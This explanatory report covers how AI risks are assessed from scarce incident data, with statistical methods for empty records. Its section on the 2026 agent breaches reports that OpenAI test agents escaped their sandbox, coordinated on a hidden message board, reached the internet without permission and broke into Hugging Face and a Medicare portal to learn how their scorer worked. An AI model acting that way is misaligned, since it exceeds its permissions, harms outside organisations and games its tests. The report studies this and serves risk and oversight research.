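# Assessing AI risks when incident data is scarce and scattered across disciplines

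## Why AI risks are judged without a long record of harm

AI risk assessment means estimating what harm artificial intelligence systems could do, how likely that harm is and how bad it would be. Governments use these estimates when they write rules, and AI companies use them when they decide whether a system is safe to release. In many older fields, assessment starts with a count of past incidents, such as the number of warehouse fires over a given period. For AI, the count covers only a few years, and for some of the worst harms under discussion there are no incidents to count yet. Analysts therefore also rely on laboratory tests, measured trends, expert opinion and other evidence from fields with different methods and vocabulary.

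### Hazard, near miss, incident and risk

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, describes an AI agent as a system that can plan and act towards goals with the tools available to it. For example, a security firm might run an agent that can break into computer systems, using it to find weak points in its clients' networks so that the clients can fix them.

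A hazard is something that could plausibly lead to harm, whether or not it has done so, so the agent is a hazard from the day it starts working. If it strays out of a client's network and tries to log in to a hospital's server, but a firewall stops it, the event is a near miss. A near miss could have caused harm but did not, either by luck or, as here, because a safeguard worked. If the agent gets in and takes down the appointment system, and patients go untreated, the event is an incident, which is an event where the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. A risk is a possible harm, described by its likelihood and severity. An invented example is "a 2 per cent chance that the agent shuts a hospital for a day within the next year".

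These definitions are close to those in *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the OECD, the intergovernmental organisation for economic cooperation. That paper classes near misses as hazards, but other bodies classify them differently. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, counts any "near harm event" as an incident, while the OECD's own monitor keeps hazards separate from incidents, as *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) points out. The blocked login at the hospital's firewall could therefore be an incident in the first database and a hazard in the second.

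*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares several legal definitions of an AI incident. The EU AI Act counts an event as a "serious incident" only if it causes actual harm, which excludes a blocked login attempt. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable models, also mostly requires harm. Even without harm, though, a developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if this happens outside a test and materially raises catastrophic risk. A total of "AI incidents" therefore means little unless readers know which definition was used.

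### A dangerous capability is a source of risk

The difference between a hazard and a risk is older than the debate about AI. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, explained it with the ocean. The ocean is a hazard. Someone who crosses it in a rowboat runs a great risk, and a passenger on the liner Queen Elizabeth runs a small one, because the ship is a safeguard. They wrote the relation as

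risk = hazard / safeguards

This is more a way of thinking than a method of calculation. It implies that more safeguards can make a risk as small as one likes but never zero. The same agent poses a different risk to a bank that repairs its software every week than to a clinic whose software is ten years old.

Their exact definition starts from three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each answer gives a triplet (sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ), where sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ the damage. The risk is the whole set:

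R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Kaplan and Garrick define a hazard as the set of pairs (sᵢ, xᵢ), each pairing a scenario with its consequence but leaving out its probability. A demonstration of the agent's skill gives an analyst roughly this information. She can now describe possible break-ins and put some figure on the damage, but she has no probabilities for them.

Kaplan and Garrick also disliked the common formula "probability times consequence". Suppose the agent brings a 10 per cent yearly chance of a $1 million loss and a 0.01 per cent chance of a $1 billion loss. Both products come to $100,000, even though a large company can absorb the first loss and the second could bankrupt it.

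The probability of harm, p, depends on more than what the agent can do. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, calls capabilities "risk sources, not risks in themselves". Before the agent harms a hospital, someone must obtain it and choose to use it that way, or the agent must attack without being directed to. The hospital must also have a weakness that the agent can exploit, and its staff must fail to stop the intrusion in time. A more capable agent can raise the risk at several of these points, because single steps succeed more often, an attacker can try more targets in a day, and people without training can attempt what used to take an expert.

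More skilled AI can also lower the risk. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that an AI agent in one competition found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities (weaknesses that an intruder can exploit) in real software. A defender who finds these first can repair them, but the researchers considered it uncertain whether attackers or defenders would gain more from AI. A rising test score is therefore a reason to reassess the risk, but it does not show how much the risk has changed or, by itself, whether the risk has risen or fallen.

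### Why the record is short

*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) combines three databases for a total of 1,901 incidents, and Bengio and colleagues regard the evidence on some harms, such as those from AI-generated media, as robust. But analysts lack a long series of comparable cases, each detailed enough to learn from, for the risks that worry them most.

One reason is that AI systems and their use change quickly. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that pace, the length doubles three to six times in two years, so the systems involved in an incident two years ago could complete tasks only a tenth to a sixtieth as long as today's systems can. An analyst can count older and newer incidents together, but it is far from clear that they are the same kind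 of event. The number of people exposed also changes quickly. ChatGPT, for example, reached 100 million users in two months.

The worst harms are also rare. As Jackson and colleagues summarise it, SB 53 sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and people want to assess such risks before many events of that size occur. Bengio and colleagues write that the evidence on risks that depend on future capabilities consists of modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theoretical analysis.

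Rarity alone need not prevent analysts from estimating a risk. In 1975 the Reactor Safety Study estimated the risk of catastrophic failure in nuclear plants by breaking it down into smaller events and giving each a probability. That approach works when engineers can say in advance how a machine may fail. Jackson and colleagues argue that engineers cannot do this for the most advanced AI systems, which do many kinds of work in open-ended surroundings.

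Companies hold much of the data that does exist. Bengio and colleagues report that developers leave unpublished much of what they know about their models' training data, the safety problems found during development and the results of internal tests. Some of the reasons are legitimate, such as trade secrets and security, but outsiders still have to estimate the risks without this information. Kaplan and Garrick recall a man in Los Angeles who did not know there was a rattlesnake in his mailbox. He would have said that reaching in was not risky, while anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed. Similarly, a firm that has watched its agent leave a test network knows of a danger that outsiders, such as a hospital, do not know about.

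Many incidents also never become public. The OECD's *AI Incidents* page gives this as the reason its monitor starts from international media, and it calls the incidents in the press and academic publications "likely to be only a small subset". Signs of harm may appear at a cloud provider, at a partner company or in an application that somebody else built on the model, and Sidhu and colleagues conclude that no single actor can see them all. They cite an analysis of AI cloud services in which automated monitors missed many incidents, and people reported 38.3 per cent of the total.

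Other industries supplement a sparse record of harm by collecting near misses. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) reports that international aviation rules require near misses to be investigated under a no-blame principle, and that the Basel II rules for banks treat them as an input to risk management. AI has no widely adopted system like this, according to Sidhu and colleagues, so the blocked login at the hospital would most likely be recorded only in a firewall log.

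The last difficulty is establishing what part AI played. Jackson and colleagues note that the portals where security specialists track software vulnerabilities typically do not record AI's contribution, even where other sources confirm it. They expect the problem to grow, because measuring how much AI adds to the number or success of attacks requires a comparison with attacks made without AI, and those become harder to identify as attackers make AI part of their ordinary operations. News reports can also omit AI's role, as they would if criminals used the agent to attack a clinic and the newspaper mentioned only "malware". When *Whose Risks Count?* screens news events that no human-edited database covers, it leaves out ordinary malware unless the summary says that AI is part of how it works. This rule is sensible, since every computer virus might otherwise be counted as an AI incident, but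 it would also exclude the attack on the clinic.

*Whose Risks Count?* treats one harmful event, or one continuous episode, as a single incident, and includes later lawsuits and fines in it. This rule has a similar side effect, since the count would presumably go up by only one if the agent broke into forty clinics in one weekend's campaign.

This creates what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. Governments that act early on weak evidence may adopt measures that are ineffective or harmful, but if they wait for strong evidence, it may come too late to prevent the damage.

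### Why the evidence is scattered

The agent runs on a general-purpose model that may also answer questions about viruses, write advertising copy and keep lonely people company. Each field studies the uses that its methods can examine.

- Machine-learning researchers give the agent tasks in a controlled setting and record what it can do and how it tends to behave. They see the capability better than anyone. They do not see who would use it or against whom, and models have begun to distinguish tests from real use more often, which makes the results harder to trust.
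- Security specialists look at attackers, weaknesses and victims. Analyses by AI companies, which Bengio and colleagues summarise, indicate that criminals and state-associated groups already use general-purpose AI in their operations.
- Biologists are interested in the model underneath. It can give details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions, and the question they are equipped to answer is whether a novice could do anything with them at the bench. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not exclude that the models would help novices make weapons. How far the difficulty of getting and handling materials still holds such people back remains hard to assess.
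- Economists measure employment, wages and costs. The early evidence in Bengio and colleagues' review, which covers work published before December 2025, shows no effect on overall employment but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations such as writing. Economists would also notice that the hospital pays for much of the damage from a break-in, so that the agent's developer has less reason to spend money on preventing it.
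- Psychologists study the people around the system. If an employee must approve each of the agent's steps, a good deal depends on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output without enough scrutiny.
- Lawyers ask who is responsible when the model's developer, the firm that built the agent on it, the client and the user all had a hand in the outcome. Law also creates data. Under SB 53 a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and 24 hours where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

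These people each measure a different quantity. A success rate on test tasks, a list of breached companies and a change in wages cannot be combined into an overall estimate of risk without further assumptions.

Differences in vocabulary are another obstacle. What a safety engineer calls a hazard, a security specialist usually calls a vulnerability, according to the glossary in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025). *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) distinguishes safety work, which protects outsiders from the AI system, from security work, which protects the system from malicious outsiders, and adds that security reports need more information about the attacker. The agent that strayed to the hospital is a safety matter. If a criminal had hijacked it and sent it there, it would be a security matter too, and two teams might describe the same login attempt in reports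 with little in common. Specialists in modelling AI risk also have to work across disciplines. Jackson and colleagues trace their own methods to five separate research traditions, from nuclear safety engineering to the study of intolerable risks, and consider none of them sufficient alone.

### Experimental, historical and expert data

Jackson and colleagues sort what goes into a risk estimate into three kinds of data, whichever field it comes from.

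Experimental data come from tests, simulations and benchmarks (standard sets of tasks on which researchers compare systems). For the agent, the data could be the share of practice networks it enters, or a measure of uplift, which is the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system rather than other available tools. Such results are good evidence that a capability exists, but much weaker evidence of how often anyone would use it or how much damage would follow.

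Historical data are observations of what has happened, including incident reports and the threat intelligence that security firms collect on attackers. They might show how many hospitals were hacked last year and how much the attacks cost them. Unlike tests, these data record real harms, but the reports are selective, estimates of damage vary widely between sources, and details about which AI tools the attackers used are often missing.

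Expert data are estimates that analysts obtain from specialists through a structured procedure. For example, nobody has a count of the criminal groups that would adopt the agent within a year, so analysts have to ask people who follow such groups. The method has been used in nuclear safety and in the study of terrorism. It takes time and a trained facilitator, and experts share the usual mental biases. Jackson and colleagues observe that experts also struggle to give informed judgements without earlier tests or incidents to calibrate on, so a gap in the first two kinds of data weakens expert data as well. Jackson and colleagues would like to see all three kinds combined, and they list how to select and aggregate them as an open problem.

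## What incident records show, and what an empty record proves

Most data on AI harm come from news reports, which researchers collect and sort into public databases. In 2026 some also came from AI companies' internal investigations, after AI agents broke into the systems of outside organisations. Both sources are good evidence that certain harms can happen, but much weaker evidence of how often they happen. When a database holds no case of some harm, analysts also need a way to judge how much evidence that absence provides.

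### How three trackers count incidents

The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, relies on human editors to check each submitted case against a minimum level of AI involvement. It merges news reports of the same event into one entry, as Booth (2026) explains in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 362 incidents for 2025 and 233 for 2024. Before 2022, the yearly total had stayed below 100. The totals for past years keep changing, so someone who looks up the 2024 figure again a few months later may find a different number.

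The OECD's monitor leaves the sorting to machines. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it works as follows:

1. A news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day groups articles about the same happening into an "event" and tags the events that involve AI.
2. A small language model discards events that look irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events, using a summary of each.
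3. The models then classify the articles one by one, and the majority decides. If two of an event's three articles describe only possible harm, an "incident" becomes a "hazard".
4. Another model writes a title and a summary and records details such as the country and the type of harm.
5. The system finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

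The OECD's monitor takes in about 1,000 AI events a day. The OECD gives two figures for how many it records as incidents or hazards, around 10 a day in one place and an average of 30 in another. Stanford HAI reports a peak of 435 incidents in January 2026 and a six-month average of 326 a month, or about 11 a day. That is close to the lower OECD figure, though hazards might account for the gap with the higher one.

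The monitor collects articles on an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later coverage will probably be misclassified as a separate event. If the agent from the earlier example shut down a hospital in March and a court ruled on the case in June, the monitor could count the ruling as a second incident.

The third tracker, from MIT, uses a language model to label each incident in the AI Incident Database by severity, cause and type of risk, based on the database's reports. It does not look for new cases. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small check of those labels. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research separately read the reports on 10 incidents, labelled them under five classification schemes, and then settled their differences. Eight language models labelled the same incidents.

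For scales with a natural order, such as severity, the researchers measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ Oᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼ Eᵢⱼ), with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)²

Here Oᵢⱼ is the share of cases that one rater puts in category i and the other in category j, and Eᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Because the distance between categories is squared, a disagreement between 1 and 4 counts nine times as much as one between 2 and 3.

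Agreement between the two people was only 0.31 on severity, which is "fair" on the usual scale, and 0.56 on the risk tiers of the EU AI Act, where four of the eight models scored below zero. After the researchers rewrote the instructions, the best model, Opus 4.6, matched or beat the human level of agreement on all five schemes. But they had based the new wording on mistakes on the same ten incidents, so the result probably overstates the model's performance. MIT plans to hold back a separate set of cases for later checks. With ten incidents, changing a single label can also move a score by 10 percentage points.

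The human score of 0.31 matters more than the ranking of the models, because a chart of "severe AI incidents" depends on a judgement that two trained readers often make differently. Agreeing with people as well as they agree with each other is therefore a weak test for a model.

### Why a count is not a rate

Between 2024 and 2025 the count in the AI Incident Database rose by 55 per cent. Three things could have driven the rise:

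reported incidents = uses of AI × harms per use × share of harms that reach the record

If people used AI 55 per cent more in 2025 and nothing else changed, the count would have risen just as much without AI becoming any more dangerous per use. None of the three trackers measures how much people use AI, so we can't tell from them whether the rise came from greater use or from greater danger per use.

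The share of harms that reach the record also varies. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, told Booth that growing media scrutiny accounts for part of the increase. Readers submit only some of the incidents that the press reports. Stanford HAI adds that the database leans towards English-language media and high-profile cases, so it may under-represent regions that are harder to cover.

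At a conference in January 2026, the OECD (2026) presented one correction, which divides the number of incidents by the number of all AI-related news events that its system detects. Incidents had increased, but this ratio had stayed stable. The stable ratio is a reason not to read the raw count as a sign that AI is becoming more harmful, although news coverage is a poor measure of how much AI is used. If newspapers print more stories about AI share prices, for example, the ratio can stay stable while harm per use rises.

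A survey has a better-defined denominator. Stanford HAI, working with the consultancy McKinsey, found that 8 per cent of organisations reported AI incidents in 2024 and again in 2025. Among those that did, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30 to 50 per cent. The survey counts organisations rather than uses, has no responses from China, and depends on what managers know and will admit.

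Comparisons between types of harm have the same problem. Booth reports that incidents of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025, while malicious use had grown eightfold since 2022. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts reports into 14 themes and finds that some take a growing share of coverage, some come and go, and others decline. A decline could mean less harm or just less media interest. Some harms, such as a gradual loss of privacy, rarely produce a newsworthy event.

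There is also a real case similar to the forty hacked clinics counted as one incident. Booth cites an estimate that xAI's chatbot, Grok, produced 6,700 sexualised images per hour after an update in late December 2025.

More than a third of recorded incidents since 2023 involve an unknown AI developer, according to Booth. When a fake video circulates on Facebook, reporters can name Meta, which owns the site, but they rarely know which tool made the video. A ranking of companies by number of incidents therefore partly measures how visible they are.

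Companies could fill many of these gaps but have a legal reason not to. McGregor (2026), founder of the AI Incident Database, argues in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that a written record of harm can become evidence in a lawsuit. In March 2026 a jury held Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with roughly 2,000 similar suits awaiting the outcome. Instead of incident records, many companies keep user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without using the word "harm".

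### The agent breaches of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills on a set of tasks called ExploitGym. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the agents escaped their isolated test environment and obtained credentials and some private data. A month earlier, another OpenAI agent had entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system.

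| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents got in | 11 July | 18 June |
| OpenAI knew | 20 July | August |
| Victim knew | by 16 July, when it disclosed the breach | September, after an email from OpenAI on the 10th |
| Public knew of OpenAI's role | 21 July | late September |

The first accounts of the Hugging Face breach got important things wrong or left them out. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that people had assumed one or two agents were involved. Fortune (2026) explained in late July that the agents had been looking for test answers in Hugging Face's datasets.

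Two staff members of METR, an organisation that studies what AI agents can do, and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and some 700 agents joined the attack.

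The investigators could also read the agents' written reasoning, which no reporter had seen. Many agents had already worked out the answers to their tasks. They wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had found the answers, and they seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. In its account, published the same day, OpenAI still describes looking up solutions online as a primary driver, but it agrees about the mistaken belief, so the two accounts differ only in emphasis.

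OpenAI's internal data show that, before the breach, none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. These 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents with an apparently impossible task looked for a way around it. Other developers can check whether they give persistent agents unsolvable tasks, and those that do now have a reason to examine what the agents do next.

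Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. In late May, more than six weeks before the attack, one OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. The people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was. In the terms used here, the late May events were near misses or hazards, and a database built from news could not have included them at the time.

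Even the two companies involved had to combine what they knew. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the events from a conference talk by OpenAI. On Willison's account, OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI had seen its agents misbehave but didn't know they were behind the attack that Hugging Face had seen and couldn't attribute.

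The METR investigation also has limits. OpenAI set the dates in scope and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, and they could not question the main model, which OpenAI had made inaccessible. Because most of the 1,300 transcripts were extremely long, the investigators relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. The same model ran about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. The investigators caught several errors in its analysis and could not rule out that it had misled them. Their figures for the number of agents and messages are more reliable than their account of why the agents acted as they did.

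How OpenAI selected the data also mattered. It first supplied about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of intrusion. Such a sample can help show how attackers reason, but not how common they are. OpenAI later searched for every agent that had touched the message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts. Outsiders still cannot calculate a rate, because OpenAI has disclosed only that it launched at least tens of thousands of agents. The share that joined the attack would be 7 per cent if the total was 10,000, or 0.7 per cent if it was 100,000.

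The Medicare case came to light only because OpenAI reviewed its old training and test runs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the company found the breach in August and wrote to a publicly listed email address on 10 September, twelve weeks after the event. OpenAI said no personal health records were involved. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the breach might never have come to light without the email. By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents with its agents and was still searching about 50 petabytes of data.

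### What developers must report

Reporting laws could increase the share of harms that get recorded. California's SB 53, which sets reporting deadlines of 15 days and 24 hours, has been in force since January 2026. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will give large developers 72 hours to report incidents. Australia is considering a mandatory scheme, which OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome.

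These duties might not have brought the 2026 breaches to light sooner. McGregor notes that the EU and Californian rules cover only the most serious or safety-critical cases. SB 53's rule on models that deceive their developers applies outside tests, and the Hugging Face breach began inside one, so it is debatable whether the rule covers that breach. A deadline also does not help while a company is unaware of an incident, as OpenAI was in the Medicare case until August.

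McGregor advises governments to start with security incidents, because governments already have systems for collecting reports of software weaknesses and face less opposition in that area. A bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, H.R. 9333, would define the main terms and prepare for federal reporting. The Decoder reports that METR has asked companies to log cases of agents acting against their developers' intentions and to investigate the worst, and that METR had already documented dozens more across the major developers.

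### What a run without incidents can prove

In July 2026, a search of public records for AI agents that had entered Medicare's systems would have found none. To see how much an empty record like this proves, suppose the security firm from the earlier example has placed its agent with 1,000 clients, and nobody has reported it straying into another organisation's network.

Let p be the chance of such an event in one deployment. Assume for now that p is the same for every client, that the deployments do not affect one another, and that somebody notices every event. The probability that n deployments all pass without an event is then

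(1 − p)ⁿ

If p were 1 per cent, a clean run of 1,000 would have a probability of about 0.004 per cent, so the record is strong evidence against a risk that high. If p were 0.1 per cent, a clean run would have a probability of 37 per cent, so the record is quite compatible with that. Statisticians usually draw the line at the value of p for which the clean run has a probability of 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

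n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) explained it in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* to doctors, who often have to judge a treatment from a short series of patients without complications. For the security firm, the upper bound is 3/1,000, or 0.3 per cent. If p were higher than that, a record this clean would turn up less than one time in twenty. This does not mean that p has a 95 per cent chance of lying below 0.3 per cent.

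The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace answered a slightly different question: how probable is an event in the next trial? His rule treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally plausible at the start. After n trials without an event, the plausibility of each value is proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ, and the average value of p is

1/(n + 2)

With s events in n trials, the rule gives (s + 1)/(n + 2). For the security firm, that is 1/1,002, or about 0.1 per cent, a third of the upper bound.

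| Trials without an event | Rule of three | Exact 95% bound | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 25.9% | 8.3% |
| 100 | 3% | 2.95% | 0.98% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.299% | 0.0998% |

Laplace's rule gives an estimate of the risk, while the rule of three gives the highest risk reasonably consistent with the record. A hospital that wants to know how high the risk could be should use the rule of three. Laplace's rule also depends on its starting point. Before the first deployment, it puts the probability that an agent shuts down a hospital at one half, which hardly anyone would accept.

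The rule of three can also help estimate how complete a dataset is. Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random from the agents' board and looked for the transcript behind each one. If they had traced all 100, the rule would imply that agents missing from their data sent no more than about 3 per cent of the messages. They concluded that their data included the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the activity.

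### When some events go unnoticed

The calculation changes if some events escape notice. Let d be the probability that somebody detects and reports an event. An event that shows up in the record then has a probability of p × d per deployment, and the bound becomes

p ≈ 3/(n × d)

If people notice only a fifth of events, the security firm's bound rises from 0.3 per cent to 3/(1,000 × 0.2), or 1.5 per cent. Laplace's estimate also grows about fivefold, to roughly 0.5 per cent.

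Multiplying the bound by n gives 3/d, the expected number of real events that the empty record still allows. With d at one fifth, that is 15 events among the firm's 1,000 clients. Since 3/d does not depend on the number of deployments, only a better search, not a larger set of records, reduces the number of events that may have been missed.

KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, told the Australian inquiry it had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found no breach of an Australian government website. There could still be about three real cases if its search would catch nine in ten, or about 3,000 if it would catch one in a thousand. Anthropic's finding is still better evidence than the lack of reports from a company that has not looked, but its strength depends on d, the share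 of real cases the search would catch. A developer could measure d by planting known cases among the transcripts and counting how many the search finds.

Such a measurement applies only to the kind of event that was planted. OpenAI used what it learned from the July breach to make its monitors better at catching similar behaviour, so d has presumably risen for agents that leave each other messages. But d could be far lower for a form of misbehaviour that nobody has seen yet.

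### When deployments differ or share a weakness

The rule of three also assumes that p stays the same. If 900 of the firm's 1,000 deployments ran on last year's model, only 100 are direct evidence about the new one, and the bound for the new model is 3 per cent. OpenAI found that complex forms of cheating became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the model behind the July attack. It also found that the main participants were agents using an exceptionally large amount of reasoning effort. Thousands of short, uneventful runs would have been a poor guide to what those agents did over several days. An older record can also overstate the risk if the company fixed a flaw after an incident.

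It is harder to justify assuming independence for AI agents than for patients. Copies of one model share its weaknesses and often run on the same infrastructure, and in July they also passed each other instructions. Most of the 700 attackers joined in after others had started, so they don't count as 700 separate pieces of evidence about how often an agent turns to attack. Clean runs aren't independent evidence either. A thousand runs in which no agent came across a message board are little evidence of what those agents would do if they found one.

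Survey statisticians handle this by shrinking the sample. If the deployments come in batches of m, and outcomes within a batch have a correlation of ρ (0 for no connection, 1 for identical outcomes), the effective number of trials is roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose the firm's 1,000 deployments come in 50 batches of 20 that each share one configuration. With a correlation of 0.1 within batches, they count as about 345 independent trials, and the bound rises to 0.9 per cent. With a correlation of 1, they count as 50, and the bound is 6 per cent. If people also notice only a fifth of the failures that hit a whole batch, the bound reaches about 30 per cent, a hundred times the original figure. The record is the same in every case, so an analyst who quotes only "1,000 deployments without an incident" leaves out the correlation and detection rate needed to calculate the bound.

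Even with perfect detection and independence, clean records are weak evidence about very rare events. To show that the chance of a disaster is below one in a million per deployment, the rule of three requires 3 million deployments without a disaster. Counting by year gives even weaker evidence. Suppose that four years of widespread chatbot use have passed without an AI catastrophe. Four trials are too few for the rule of three, but the exact formula gives an upper bound of 53 per cent on the annual chance of a catastrophe, and Laplace's rule gives an estimate of 17 per cent. These figures are high because four observations can rule out very little, so they are not a reason to expect a catastrophe.

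### When the event destroys the record

Some events remove the evidence that they happened. When OpenAI rebuilt the affected server in early July, it also wiped the agents' first message board, and Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from before the rebuild. A clinic that goes bankrupt after a cyberattack will not answer next year's survey, so the survey makes such attacks look less harmful than they are.

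Human extinction is the extreme case, because nobody would be left to record it. Detection probability for extinction is zero, and the bound 3/(n × d) no longer exists. Anyone who looks back on history will find that humanity has survived so far, whether the yearly risk was one in ten or one in a billion:

P(no extinction in the record, given that somebody is there to look) = 1, for every p

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Here it is 1 for any two levels of risk, so on this reasoning survival favours neither of them. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) extended the argument in *Anthropic Shadow* to disasters that fall short of extinction but could have led to it. Observers will tend to find too few of these in their recent past and so underestimate how often they occur. (The word "anthropic" refers here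 to the effect of being an observer and has nothing to do with the company.)

Some argue that survival is informative. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad and finds that every marksman has missed. He could not have observed any other outcome, yet he would be right to suspect that they missed on purpose. By the same logic, humanity's survival is evidence of low risk, because surviving n years has the ordinary probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is higher when the annual risk p is lower. The dispute is over whether analysts should take their own existence as given or count it as evidence.

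Whether human survival counts as evidence of low risk currently makes little practical difference for AI. Four years of survival with capable AI are compatible with a yearly risk of up to 53 per cent if survival counts fully as evidence, and with any level of risk if it doesn't count at all. The much longer record of human survival before capable AI can't fill the gap, because the hazard didn't exist then.

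Smaller events that leave witnesses are more useful. An analyst can write the risk of a disaster as

rate of precursors × chance that a precursor becomes a disaster

A precursor is a near miss or a lesser incident on the same path to harm, such as agents reaching the internet without permission. Companies can count precursors if they look for them, and Jackson and colleagues describe how to update a risk model using observed incidents. The probability that a precursor leads to harm is harder to estimate from records. OpenAI's agents first got unauthorised internet access in May and attacked Hugging Face in July, but we can't tell from one such sequence how many others would have ended harmlessly.

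## What tests and experiments can establish

Incident records contain only events that have happened and that somebody noticed. In a test, researchers create the situation, so they know how many attempts there were and can usually see how each one went. They can also study a harm before it occurs. The difficulty is external validity, or how far a test result holds in the real world.

### Five kinds of test

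Tests differ in how many steps separate their results from actual harm. The table lists the kinds of test from most steps to fewest, using the security firm's agent as the example.

| Test | What it measures | What must still happen before a hospital suffers harm |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Whether the agent can solve a fixed set of standard tasks | Someone must turn the agent on a hospital, it must combine its skills over many steps, and the defences must fail |
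| Red-team exercise | Whether people who play the attacker can get past the agent's safeguards | Real attackers must find a way past them too, and the help they get must work |
| Simulated environment | Whether the agent can carry out a long attack on a practice network | The hospital's network must be as weak as the practice one, and its staff must fail to step in |
| Trial with human participants | The uplift that people gain from the agent | People who want to do harm must get similar help and complete the steps that the trial left out |
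| Test on live systems | What the agent does to real systems and people | The same behaviour must occur outside the test and get past every remaining safeguard |

Benchmarks are cheap to run and easy to repeat. For example, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced models, uses hacking exercises of graded difficulty. No model could complete the expert-level ones before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. But each exercise tests a skill in isolation. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides a criminal attack on a large company into six parts, from the number of criminal groups to the damage per attack, and uses a hacking benchmark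 to inform only one, the creation of malware.

If a red team gets past an agent's safeguards, it has proved that they have a weakness. If it fails, the safeguards may be good, or the team may have lacked time, skill or access.

Tests closer to actual harm leave out fewer of the steps that lead to it, but they cost more, so researchers run fewer of them. This ranking by closeness to harm is approximate, since researchers may learn less about an attack from a human trial of one small task than from a simulation of a whole network.

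Most of these tests measure what a system can do when asked. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes this ability from propensity, the tendency to use it, and argues that a successful demonstration is weak evidence of when a system would attempt the task. For example, an agent that can break into a hospital when instructed to may never do so on its own.

### A trial with laboratory novices

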